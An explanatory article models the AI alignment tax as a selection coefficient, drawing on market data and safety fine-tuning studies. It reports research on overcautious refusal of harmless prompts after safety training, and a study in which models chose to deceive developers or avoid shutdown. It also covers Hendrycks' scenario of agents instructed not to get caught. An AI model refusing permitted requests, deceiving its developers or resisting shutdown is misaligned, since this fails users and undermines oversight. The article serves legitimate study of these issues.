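# The alignment tax as a selection coefficient against safety-constrained AI agents

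## What the alignment tax is and what a selection coefficient measures

An alignment tax, which some writers call a safety tax, is what a developer or buyer gives up to have an AI system that keeps to safety constraints. They may give up capability, money, users or time. For instance, a company that trains its model to refuse help with cyberattacks pays people to write and check the training examples, releases the model later, and loses some legitimate customers whose security work looks too much like an attacker's.

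The tax matters beyond one company's accounts because developers copy AI systems. They run more copies of a system that earns well, build its successor from the same weights or training recipe, and retire systems that earn badly. If constrained systems earn a little less, each round of copying leaves them with a slightly smaller share of the computers that run AI. Population geneticists express this kind of handicap as a single number, the selection coefficient. We can use it to calculate whether the constrained systems' share shrinks and how fast.

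### How the term developed

*Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the spread of the term to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky was concerned with time. The EA Forum's entry *alignment tax* lists his February 2017 page, "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time" (an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people across most kinds of mental work). Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019) maps the problems involved in making AI go well, and Rohin Shah, commenting on it, described the tax as the extra technical cost of safety. According to the EA Forum's summary, Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the algorithms that are easier to align or by making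 existing ones easier to align.

LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With a maximal tax, alignment destroys all performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no system. According to the entry, the actual tax probably lies between these extremes, though it can also be negative.

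*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) tested language models of different sizes with and without a long prompt made of fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two sets of Python programming problems, the small models did worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, more or less regardless of model size. A prompt is about the mildest possible intervention, and Askell and colleagues warned that stronger ones might still reduce performance. But *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported a similar result for training: large models trained on people's judgements of their answers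 beat plain language models on virtually every capability test.

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, in circulation by January 2023, separates a performance tax (capability lost compared with an unaligned baseline), a development tax (researcher time, computing, pay for human feedback) and a time-to-deployment tax (the calendar time between a pretrained model and a sufficiently aligned one). Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra computing an aligned model needs during use to recover its lost score. A model that must always write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. His rough guess for the development tax on InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's own development cost. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes nearly the same distinction, between performance,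 cost and date.

Leike also explained how an alignment tax leads to lost market share. When several companies sell similar models, customers who care about a capability move to a seller whose model has lost none of it. Customers can easily switch between models sold through a programming interface, so he thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with conservative safeguards and was less widely adopted than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which had fewer restrictions. He called this only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways.

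"Alignment" can mean training a model to try to do what the user asks, which customers plainly like. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. "Alignment" can also mean training a model to decline, to wait for approval, or to leave certain things alone. Leike noted that the preference figures do not account for content restrictions and other such safeguards, which might carry a tax of their own. So a negative tax on helpfulness training is weak evidence about the tax on refusals.

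### Fitness and the two-type rule

A constrained agent is an AI system that keeps to a given safety constraint, and an unconstrained agent is an otherwise similar system that does not. The two need to be similar in other respects because comparing a careful company's best model with a careless company's mediocre one would mostly measure the difference in the companies' engineering.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, treat AI systems as an evolving population and measure its size in computing power. They define an individual as the computing power needed to run one copy of a reference model, so one large deployed model counts as several individuals. A lineage is a group of AI systems that inherit weights, a training recipe or a policy from one another, such as a model family. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which they estimate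 at roughly three months to a year. The fitness of a type of agent is the amount of deployed computing power it has in the next generation for each unit it has now.

The selection coefficient, written s, is the proportion by which a constrained agent's fitness falls short of an unconstrained agent's. Suppose unconstrained agents grow by 50% in a generation and constrained agents by 42.5%. Their fitnesses are 1.5 and 1.425. The second is 95% of the first, so s is 0.05. Both groups are growing quickly, so a constrained developer who looked only at its own sales would not notice the disadvantage.

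Shares depend only on the ratio of the two fitnesses, so one can set the unconstrained fitness to 1 and the constrained fitness to 1 − s. Let x be the constrained share, the fraction of the population that is constrained. After one generation the constrained agents command x(1 − s), the unconstrained agents command 1 − x, and the new constrained share is

x′ = x(1 − s) / (1 − sx).

The rule is simpler when written in terms of odds, the constrained share divided by the unconstrained share. Each generation multiplies the odds by 1 − s, so t generations multiply them by (1 − s)^t.

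If constrained agents start with 90% of a field, their odds are 9 to 1. The field is evenly split once (1 − s)^t has fallen to 1/9, which takes t = ln 9 / −ln(1 − s) generations. That is about 43 generations when s = 0.05 and about 219 when s = 0.01.

| s | Generations from 90% to 50% | Generations from 90% to 10% | Calendar time from 90% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 437 | 55 to 219 years |
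| 0.05 | 43 | 86 | 11 to 43 years |
| 0.10 | 21 | 42 | 5 to 21 years |
| 0.20 | 10 | 20 | 2.5 to 10 years |

The decline starts slowly. At s = 0.05, the constrained share falls from 90% to about 89.5% in the first generation, a change too small for most market surveys to detect. Near an even split, it falls by about 1.3 percentage points per generation. Lo and Zhao give a similar calculation for a 5% disadvantage when humans support aligned agents and others equally. Over 50 generations, about one human generation on their assumptions, the ratio of the fully aligned type to its rival falls to 0.95^50, or roughly 8%, of its initial value. If the aligned type started with a 90% share, it would end with about 41%.

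A negative s means the constraint is an advantage. If that advantage is 5%, the ratio of constrained to unconstrained agents grows by a factor of 1.05 each generation, and constrained agents that start at 10% of the population reach half of it in about 45 generations.

The selection coefficient s is different from c, the share of fitness that the constraint uses up before any rewards, penalties or added demand. If a constraint uses up 5% of an agent's fitness but brings in new customers who add 8%, then c is 0.05 and s is −0.03. Converting a cost in dollars into a value of s requires assumptions about prices and reinvestment.

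No real market would hold s constant either. A company may have a bad quarter, a chip shipment may arrive late, or a product may become fashionable. In Lo and Zhao's model, the trend in the logarithm of two types' relative size grows in proportion to the number of generations, while random fluctuations grow only with the square root of that number. The trend therefore exceeds the fluctuations eventually, but this can take many generations. Suppose luck moves the odds by about 10% in a typical generation. The trend then overtakes the noise after about four generations at s = 0.05, and after about a hundred at s = 0.01. A real coefficient of 0.01 could therefore go undetected in a decade of market data.

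### The argument that competition favours fewer constraints

The rule works for any value of s, so it gives no reason by itself to expect constrained agents to lose. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known argument that they will. It starts from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones (inheritance), and some variants spread more than others. None of these conditions requires genes. AI agents vary in their goals and planning ability. Later agents resemble earlier ones because developers customise existing versions and, even when they train a model from scratch, reuse architectures, datasets and training environments. More accurate or more efficient agents spread more because they attract more users.

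Hendrycks expects companies to give their agents goals together with side-constraints. Where one company tells its agent never to break the law, he expects a less scrupulous one to tell its agent not to get caught. This bears on the alignment tax because the law-abiding agent has fewer options. Its rival may seldom use the extra freedom, but does better when an undetected offence would be advantageous, and this advantage accumulates over many generations.

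This is sound as long as nobody else reacts to the constraint, because an agent with more options can always choose as the constrained agent would have. But a bank may hire an agent precisely because it will never falsify a record. Hendrycks grants that there are some economic incentives for safety but holds that the desire for performance outweighs them. His evidence is the history of the field, from the chess program Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, through AlphaZero, which taught itself to play, to language models whose abilities surprised their own developers. That history shows developers accepting less transparency in exchange for much more capability, but the systems differ in almost every way, so we can't estimate s by comparing them.

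Hendrycks also imagines much shorter generations than those in the table above, with several passing within minutes once AI systems build their own successors. At that rate, 43 generations would fit into a day. With generations of three months or more, even a substantial handicap leaves people years to respond.

### Human choice as the source of selection

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper to appear in *Philosophical Studies*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but regard those conditions as a bare minimum. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they argue that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, and that AI is far from the biological standard on most of them. Companies borrow ideas from one another, which mixes the lineages. Engineers make large, planned changes, while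 biological evolution mostly makes small ones. Above all, people with some foresight decide which systems get built, released and copied. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which breeders made many kinds of dog meek and obedient through a process that satisfies all three conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses the minimal definition to show that selection applies to AI, then draws conclusions about selfishness that follow only when selection is blind.

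This objection seems strong against the inference that selection will produce selfish, power-hungry machines. It is much weaker against the narrower claim that a fitness-reducing constraint loses share, because the two-type rule works the same whether a drought, a breeder or a purchasing department does the selecting. When people decide which systems to copy, their decisions determine the systems' fitness. Boudry and Friederich nearly say this when they write that the main selective pressures in a market come from consumer preferences. They point to aviation, where passengers' concern for safety, along with regulation, made flying safer under competition. They also allow that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed AI systems for lethality much as people have bred dogs for fighting.

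The comparison with breeding is also imperfect, because no one in a market chooses the share of agents that are constrained. A breeder sees the whole litter and decides what the next one should be like, but that share results from thousands of buyers each picking a product for their own purposes. Buyers can act only on what they observe. Hendrycks notes that a product can spread merely by appearing useful. By the same reasoning, a constraint that no buyer can verify adds no demand, but the alignment tax remains.

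The rule still holds when companies copy each other, though the accounting is more complicated. A developer may drop a constraint after seeing a rival do well without it, so the constrained share falls even though no lineage has died out. Fitness as defined above is a property of types of agent, so that lineage's computing counts as unconstrained in the next generation.

If buyers' and developers' choices set fitness, then s has to be measured separately for each market and each constraint. Its size matters because a coefficient of 0.01 gives institutions about ten times as many generations to react as one of 0.10. Its sign matters too, and may depend on whether the constraint is buyer-protecting (its benefit goes mainly to whoever pays for or uses the system) or third-party-protecting (its benefit goes mainly to people outside the transaction). The value of s may also change as constrained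 agents become rarer or more common, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. A single measured value could then mislead badly, because the same constraint might become rarer where few agents keep it but spread where most do.

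## How a cost becomes a loss of share

Suppose a developer adds a monitor to its coding assistant, a second model that reads every answer and blocks the dangerous ones. The monitor uses computing power, so each request costs more to serve. Answers arrive a little later, and the monitor sometimes blocks a harmless one. Testing it may also delay the release. Customers therefore get a product that is worse, more expensive or later, and some buy less or switch to a competitor. The developer earns less, so it rents fewer chips, runs fewer copies of the assistant and spends less on training the next one. If rivals without a monitor have kept growing as before, safety-constrained agents now make up a smaller share of all agents in use.

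Any of these steps can fail. The developer may keep its price the same and accept a smaller margin, so the cost never reaches the customer. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Weighted by usage, prices changed in only 0.9% of weekly observations for closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, compared with 10.5% for open models, which anyone can download and host. Anthropic charged the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

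Customers may also fail to respond. In data from Microsoft Azure, Demirer and colleagues found that just over half of firms used a single model in a given month, and most of the others gave one model more than 90% of their work. On OpenRouter, new Sonnet models drew users mainly from older Sonnets and hardly affected other companies' models. A model released late may also catch up soon. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that usage of a new model rises quickly and settles within weeks.

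Finally, lower revenue may not mean less computing. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a formal model in which developers divide their spending between safety and performance, so each dollar spent on safety is unavailable for performance. This applies to a developer that has already spent all it can, but one with cash in reserve can pay for the monitor without buying fewer chips.

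### The selection coefficient as a sum

The selection coefficient adds up everything the constraint does to fitness:

s ≈ K + L − G − A

K is the developer's added cost, L is the demand it loses, G is the demand it gains from customers who want the constraint, and A is the value of the penalties and failures it avoids. Each term is a fraction of an unconstrained agent's fitness. K and L add up to c, the cost of the constraint. Adding the terms is an approximation because the effects multiply, but the error is small when each term is a few per cent.

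If the monitor has K = 0.01, L = 0.04, G = 0.02 and A = 0.01, then s is 0.02. Without the customers who want a monitor, s would be 0.04. If the developer raises its price to recover the monitor's cost, the harm comes from lost demand, so also counting the recovered cost under K would overstate s.

G and A include only benefits that constrained agents receive and their rivals do not. Lo and Zhao point out that when AI systems help people prosper, people can supply more resources, which may benefit all lineages, including those that contributed nothing. This shared benefit gives the helpful lineage no advantage to offset its cost.

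A benchmark loss is not itself a selection coefficient (s). Suppose safety training lowers a model's score on a mathematics benchmark by three points. To calculate s from that drop, we would need to know how many customers use the model for mathematics, how many of them would leave over three points, how much revenue they bring in, and how much computing that revenue buys.

Demirer and colleagues found that, across 152 observations, one extra point on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines eight benchmarks into a score out of 100, was associated with a price about 4% higher. This correlation is only a rough guide to what customers pay for capability, because the models differed in many other ways. The value of a point also depends on the work. In late 2025, the models people used for translation averaged 32 points and those they used for programming averaged 51, while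 the best available model scored above 70. If a model near the top of that range scored slightly lower, a programming tool that used it might lose some customers, while a translation service might lose none. A model can also lose customers without scoring lower on any benchmark, if it refuses requests that no benchmark includes.

### A 2% cost, worked through

Suppose the monitor raises the cost of serving each request by 2%, and the developer raises its price by 2%. The effect on sales depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall for each 1% rise in price. If the elasticity is 3, sales fall by about 6%, since 1.02⁻³ is 0.942. Customers pay 2% more for each remaining request, so revenue falls by about 4%.

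A constrained developer that spends a fixed share of its revenue on computing then has 4% less computing in the next generation than an unconstrained rival. Its selection coefficient, s, is 0.04, twice the original cost. At that rate, constrained agents would fall from 90% of the field to half of it in about 55 generations.

The result is different if the developer pays for growth out of profit. Suppose it has revenue of $120 million, serving costs of $80 million, and $30 million of research and other fixed costs, leaving a profit of $10 million. With the monitor, revenue falls to about $115.3 million and serving costs to about $76.9 million, but fixed costs stay the same, so profit falls by more than 15%, to about $8.4 million. If the original profit would have paid for 50% more computing, the reduced profit pays for about 42% more, and s is about 0.05. If the original profit would have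 paid for only 10% more, s is about 0.014, because most of the next generation's computing already exists and the monitor reduces only the added computing.

The effect on growth is larger when profits are thin. With fixed costs of $38 million, the same developer would have started with a profit of $2 million and ended with less than $500,000.

Outside investors can weaken or strengthen the selection. Investors betting on the company's value in ten years may supply the same money despite a 4% shortfall in revenue, and s is then zero for as long as they do. But investors who back only the fastest-growing company could turn a 4% shortfall into the loss of a whole funding round.

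| How the developer pays for computing | Effect of the 2% cost | s |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of revenue | Revenue falls 4% | 0.04 |
| Profit, which would have paid for 50% growth | Profit falls more than 15% | 0.05 |
| Profit, which would have paid for 10% growth | Profit falls more than 15% | 0.014 |
| Investors who overlook the shortfall | Spending stays the same | 0 |

An elasticity of 3 is probably too high for the short run. Demirer and colleagues compared companies selling access to the same open model, where switching should be easiest, and estimated an elasticity of 1.11. In a student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) grouped each company's models into classes such as flagship and value, and estimated 0.78, or 1.10 under a different assumption about market size. With an elasticity of 1.1, the 2% price rise lowers revenue by only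 about 0.2%.

*State of AI* (2026) reports an even weaker relationship on OpenRouter, where a 10% lower price went with 0.5 to 0.7% more usage. But that figure comes from comparing different models, and better models tend to cost more, which hides some of the effect of price.

These estimates may understate what happens over a whole generation. Demirer and colleagues note that firms take time to decide whether and how much to use language models, so a brief price change reveals little about their eventual response. Large discounts can still raise usage quickly. According to *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, usage of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenRouter jumped as soon as a 50% discount began in August 2026.

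The loss of share also depends on which rivals are unconstrained. Lisk found that demand shifted about fifteen times as strongly between two open models, or between two closed ones, as between an open and a closed model. A closed model with a monitor would thus lose customers mainly to closed models without one, and an unconstrained open model would take fewer of its customers than the open model's low price suggests.

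### When a real cost is not selected against

A safety constraint doesn't change any lineage's share if it reduces every lineage's fitness by the same proportion. For example, if unconstrained agents would have grown by 50% and the monitor reduces everyone's fitness by 4%, each lineage's fitness falls from 1.5 to 1.44, and all of them grow more slowly.

A seller can also cover a cost out of its profits. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens (the small pieces of text by which sellers measure usage) on OpenRouter, at about six times the price of open models. Sellers who can charge that much more probably have some room to pay for a monitor, although they also have to recover the cost of training. Paying for the monitor out of profits reduces the next generation if the money would have bought chips, but has no effect on selection if it would have gone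 to shareholders.

Selection also requires inheritance, but a monitor is a separate program that a developer can leave out of its next product. If the developer does so, the constrained model's lower earnings leave less money for a successor that is unconstrained. The constrained share then depends on what developers decide each time they build a model. Those decisions could keep a costly constraint common for decades or quickly eliminate a cheap one.

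The last possibility is that people allocate copies for reasons other than earnings. A government might fund a national model that sells badly. A chip shortage has a similar effect, because when every developer can sell all the computing it has, the next customer on the waiting list replaces any who leaves because of the monitor. L is then close to zero until the shortage ends.

### Small steady costs and large leads

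A 2% handicap is small compared with the gains from good engineering. According to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, rewriting low-level code helped cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20%, a saving ten times the cost of the monitor. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models* (2026) reports that the price of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna fell by 80% on 30 July 2026.

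Capability leads can be just as large. If a breakthrough gave a constrained lineage 1.5 times its rivals' fitness for one generation, the monitor, at s = 0.02, would take about twenty generations to undo that gain.

But leads seldom last. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten leading models of December 2025 handled about 60% of usage on OpenRouter, and that none of them had existed that February. If constrained and unconstrained developers are equally likely to make the next breakthrough, the leads roughly cancel over many generations, while the 2% always counts against constrained agents. Those agents can gain share in the long run only if their developers take the lead more often, perhaps because careful companies also attract better engineers. Biologists call this hitchhiking, where a disadvantageous trait spreads because it occurs in the same lineage as a useful one. So a rising share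 for constrained agents would not prove that the constraint did them no harm.

### A tax that changes with capability

So far this section has treated the cost as constant from one generation to the next. In *Safety tax functions*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024) treats it as varying with how capable the technology is. The tax is the amount a developer must invest in safety, for each dollar it invests in capability, to keep the danger within some limit. At a 10% tax, that amount is ten cents.

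Some problems have a solution that can be reused with little extra effort. Builders who have fire-resistant materials can use them in much larger buildings too. Other problems keep growing with the technology, as in computer security, where new infrastructure gives attackers new ways in. Many problems are a mixture of the two. For example, error-correcting codes solve noisy signals but always make transmission slightly less efficient.

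Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to start low, because weak systems do little harm, and to peak while people are still researching how to make powerful ones safe. Later it should settle at the level safe operation requires once that research is complete. For AI, he thinks the peak will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He guesses that whether developers can coordinate to bear the tax depends most on the height of the peak, then on how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts, and how high the final level is.

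The duration of a peak in s affects the constrained share about as much as its height, because the losses compound. If s is usually 0.01 but rises to 0.20 for five generations, the constrained share falls from 90% to about 75% in those five generations, the same drop that 111 generations at 0.01 would cause. If the peak is short, a temporary subsidy or agreement could prevent most of the loss. The level at which s finally settles matters more the longer competition continues. That level might be very low if developers publish their safety research, since rivals could then use it without repeating the work, and only the running cost would separate those who apply it from those who don't.

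The tax also depends on how much safety people demand. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk, and a stricter limit on risk requires more spending for the same capability. Competition can therefore favour a careful developer over a very careful one. He suggests that the curves may lie far apart for AI, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. A developer could then save a lot by relaxing its standard a little.

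### The case against assuming a tax

*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) objects to dismissing a safety technique on the grounds that it limits what a system can do. It argues that limits often make a system more useful, as when training turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and that some capabilities have no buyers. No company today would pay for an AI system that plans billions of years ahead, so a developer that rules out such plans gives up almost nothing.

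This argument works for the extreme case but less well for the steps towards it. A commenter on *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* replied that longer planning is valuable all the way from minutes to years. A developer that limits its agents to planning three months ahead would lose customers to one that allows four, so the limit has a cost well before planning horizons reach a billion years.

The essay also argues that small alignment taxes are intolerable only in an efficient market. It predicted that a few conservative technology giants would dominate AI and that their race would settle into a comfortable oligopoly, with plenty of slack to pay for safety. If that failed, governments could require every developer to take safety measures.

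The market remains competitive. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 companies and groups with models on sale at the start of 2025 and 85 by December, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of OpenRouter usage at some point in the year. Closed models kept most of the usage even though they cost several times as much as open ones. Buyers seem to tolerate large differences in price but switch quickly when a better model appears. If so, a monitor that adds 2% to computing costs is much less of a handicap than a constraint that makes a model noticeably less capable than its rivals.

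## What safety training and monitoring cost in capability and computing

Researchers usually measure the alignment tax by testing a model on a benchmark before safety training and again afterwards:

tax = score before safety training − score after safety training.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the alignment tax so that it is negative for a model that improves, while *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts any improvement as zero. Under the second definition, the average tax across many results would be positive even if safety training had no effect and scores merely fluctuated.

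The choice of baseline matters more. The two-type rule requires a comparison with the product an unconstrained rival would sell. Researchers rarely have such a product, so they use the same model from before its safety training, which can understate the tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues start from models that developers had already trained as assistants and that refused some harmful requests, so the starting scores already reflected part of the tax. A rival that skipped safety training could also have used the time and computing to train its model further in another area, such as mathematics.

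### The experiment behind the "safety tax"

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They began with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on worked solutions. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on one of two small new datasets. Each dataset had 1,000 harmful questions, paired in one with the thought "I should not answer this question!" and a refusal, and in the other with long reasoning about why to refuse.

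They tested each version on competition mathematics (AIME24), graduate-level science (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). They also asked each version 1,000 harmful questions and had a moderation model judge the answers. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
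| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after direct refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after reasoned refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on direct refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 31 points and left the model worse at reasoning than the Qwen model it came from. Training on reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to three questions in ten.

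The model trained on reasoned refusals scored 7 points lower than s1.1-32B but almost 16 points higher than the original Qwen model, because the reasoning training had added more than the safety training took away. The 7-point loss is the relevant figure for selection, since a rival can do the same reasoning training and skip the safety training. That figure is rough because AIME24 has only 30 problems, and three of them account for almost half of the loss.

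Other models gave different results. For a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, training on reasoned refusals lowered the GPQA score from 55.6% to 54.6%, or about two questions out of 198. Huang and colleagues suggest that the drop was small because another DeepSeek model had written the refusals, so they resembled the trained model's own style. But the model's rate of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the drop may have been small because the training had little effect overall. After the same training, LIMO32B lost 8 points on GPQA and gave harmful answers slightly more often than before. Training on direct refusals lowered both models' GPQA scores by about 15 points.

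Huang and colleagues defined harm broadly, as one of their examples shows. When asked what "the f word" is in Spanish, the original s1.1-32B reasoned for more than 700 words and found the right answer. They classed that answer as harmful, though a translator would probably prefer the original model to the safety-trained versions. After training on reasoned refusals, the model still tried to help but wrongly concluded that Spanish has no equivalent beginning with f. After training on direct refusals, it declined to answer.

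Their training was also much simpler than a commercial developer's. It took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors and taught the model to imitate examples, all of which were refusals. In the corresponding stage of training its R1 model, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and described that stage as also refining the model's reasoning. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to that kind of training.

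### Why the same refusals can cost 39 points or almost none

Other researchers have since used the same direct refusals and found very different losses. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained all the parameters of the smaller s1.1-7B on these refusals. Its average score on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8% to 18.5%.

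*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training on direct refusals changed the models' average reasoning scores by amounts ranging from a loss of 4.7 points to a gain of 1.9.

These small changes are misleading because tests of mathematics and science contain almost nothing that a model would refuse. Lee and colleagues also tested the models on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Qwen3-8B refused 0.4% of these questions before the training and 37.6% after it, even though its reasoning score had gone up. The smallest model refused 83.6%.

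Lee and colleagues tried six safety methods on Qwen3-8B, and all of them raised its average reasoning score by 1.9 to 2.8 points, largely through better GPQA scores. Before training, it had scored lower on GPQA than Qwen3-4B, a model half its size. The gain more likely reflects an unusually low starting score, which almost any further training would have raised, than a benefit from learning to refuse.

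### Attempts to reduce the tax

OpenAI tried to limit the tax on InstructGPT by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the alignment training, so that the model would keep its other abilities. Sun, Zhang and colleagues note that replaying earlier training data in this way can reduce the losses, but that it uses more computing and requires the developer to find the right mixture.

Their own method needs much less ordinary data. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and each step goes in the direction that most reduces the model's error on the safety examples. Part of that step may damage other abilities. Sun, Zhang and colleagues take one or two hundred examples of each ability they want to protect, calculate which direction of change affects it, and remove that part of the safety step. If g is the safety step and u is a protected direction with length 1, the new step is

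g − (g·u)u.

For example, if the safety step is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0), the new step is (0, 4).

Qwen2.5-7B lost an average of 3.3 points across six general tests with ordinary safety fine-tuning, and 1.2 points with the projection. For Llama 3.1 8B, which had two stages of safety training, the projection reduced the average loss from 6.3 points to 1.4. Even with the projection, Llama's score for following instructions fell from 67.3% to 57.7%, far more than its average loss. The projection also lengthened fine-tuning from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though fine-tuning with ordinary data mixed in took over four hours.

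Xie and colleagues suspect that models lose ability when they learn to refuse in another model's words. They have the model rephrase each refusal and its reasoning, discard versions that ramble or comment on the task, and train it on the rest. s1.1-7B averaged 18.5% on the reasoning tests after training on the original direct refusals, but 48.7% after training on rephrased ones. Rephrasing thus recovered most of the loss, though the remaining 9 points are still a large loss. With another safety dataset, it recovered only 3.4 of the 17 points lost.

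Lee and colleagues train each model on its own responses. They tell it that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse, then keep the responses that a separate safety model approves. They also include its answers to harmless prompts. Across their seven models, reasoning scores changed by between −1.0 and +3.5 points. In an especially good result, Qwen3-4B's harmful answers on one standard test fell from 38.2% to 9.6% and its reasoning average rose from 74.5% to 77.2%, while its refusals of harmless questions rose only from 0.8% to 2.8%.

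The model whose reasoning improved by 3.5 points still gave harmful answers to 53% of the requests in the same test, down from 67%. It hardly counts as a constrained agent, so its low tax is little evidence of how high the tax would be under a reliable constraint.

Sun, Liu and colleagues further trained DeepSeek-R1, the largest model in any of these experiments at 671 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning on a mixture of safety and reasoning problems. They adjusted the safety step only when it would have made reasoning worse. R1's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. For three smaller models, average capability changed by between −0.7 and +1.5 points.

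Sun, Liu and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the tax, but their detailed results are less encouraging. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, though gains on other tests mostly hid this loss. Its refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Extra training on harmless prompts reduced this to 22.3%, but the good capability scores appear to come from the version without that training.

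Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervene much earlier, during pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added invented documents in which AI systems behave well, which made up about 1% of the training text. They then gave the models a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown. The model trained without the added documents chose the harmful action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them. On questions whose topics the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

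After the same later training, the models with added documents scored an average of 2 to 4 points lower across seven capability tests than those without. Some of the difference may be chance, because each training run took about 20,000 hours of processor time, too much for Tice and colleagues to repeat. But their baseline is closer than most to an unconstrained rival, because they trained the two models in nearly the same way throughout. Their constraint also limits what an agent does on its own initiative rather than which requests it accepts, so the agent need not turn customers away.

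### The tax differs by language

These capability figures come mainly from tests in English. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four large open models with and without refusal training in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. For each language, it used 300 harmless prompts that sound sensitive, and GPT-5-mini judged which of each pair of answers was more helpful. The paper defines the cost as how often the judge preferred the model without refusal training, so 50% means no overall preference.

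Refusal training reduced helpfulness more in the other languages than in English for Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B. The differences were smaller for Llama-3.3-70B. In many cases, speakers of other languages also got less protection from harmful answers. Chinese speakers generally got about as much protection as English speakers, but most of the models lost more helpfulness in Chinese than in English.

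Qwen3-32B showed the opposite pattern. Its alignment tax was 57.4% in English, 55.6% in Chinese, and between 44% and 47% in Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. Yoon and colleagues think its safety training had little effect outside English, and so gave users of other languages little protection and imposed little tax on them. To check their method, they trained two versions of the smaller Qwen3-8B that differed only in 20,000 training examples, which were English safety examples for one version and ordinary examples for the other. The tax was again highest in English, at 57.9%, compared with an average of 41.6% in the other languages. Their broader claim that the tax is consistently higher for people who use languages other than English therefore seems too strong.

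Refusals explained most of the loss only on the prompts closest to the boundary between harmless and harmful. On the other two sets of prompts, models with refusal training refused about as often as those without it, but tended to give fewer practical steps and cover less of the topic, a loss that counting only refusals would miss.

The same model may therefore have a different selection coefficient in different countries. A customer in Seoul could have more reason than one in London to switch to an unconstrained rival, and a developer that tests only in English would not see why.

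### The running cost of a monitor

Safety fine-tuning takes little computation. Huang and colleagues' longer run took about 15 minutes, and Lee and colleagues needed about three hours on two processors for their smallest model. A developer does this once per model, whereas a monitor adds computation to every request.

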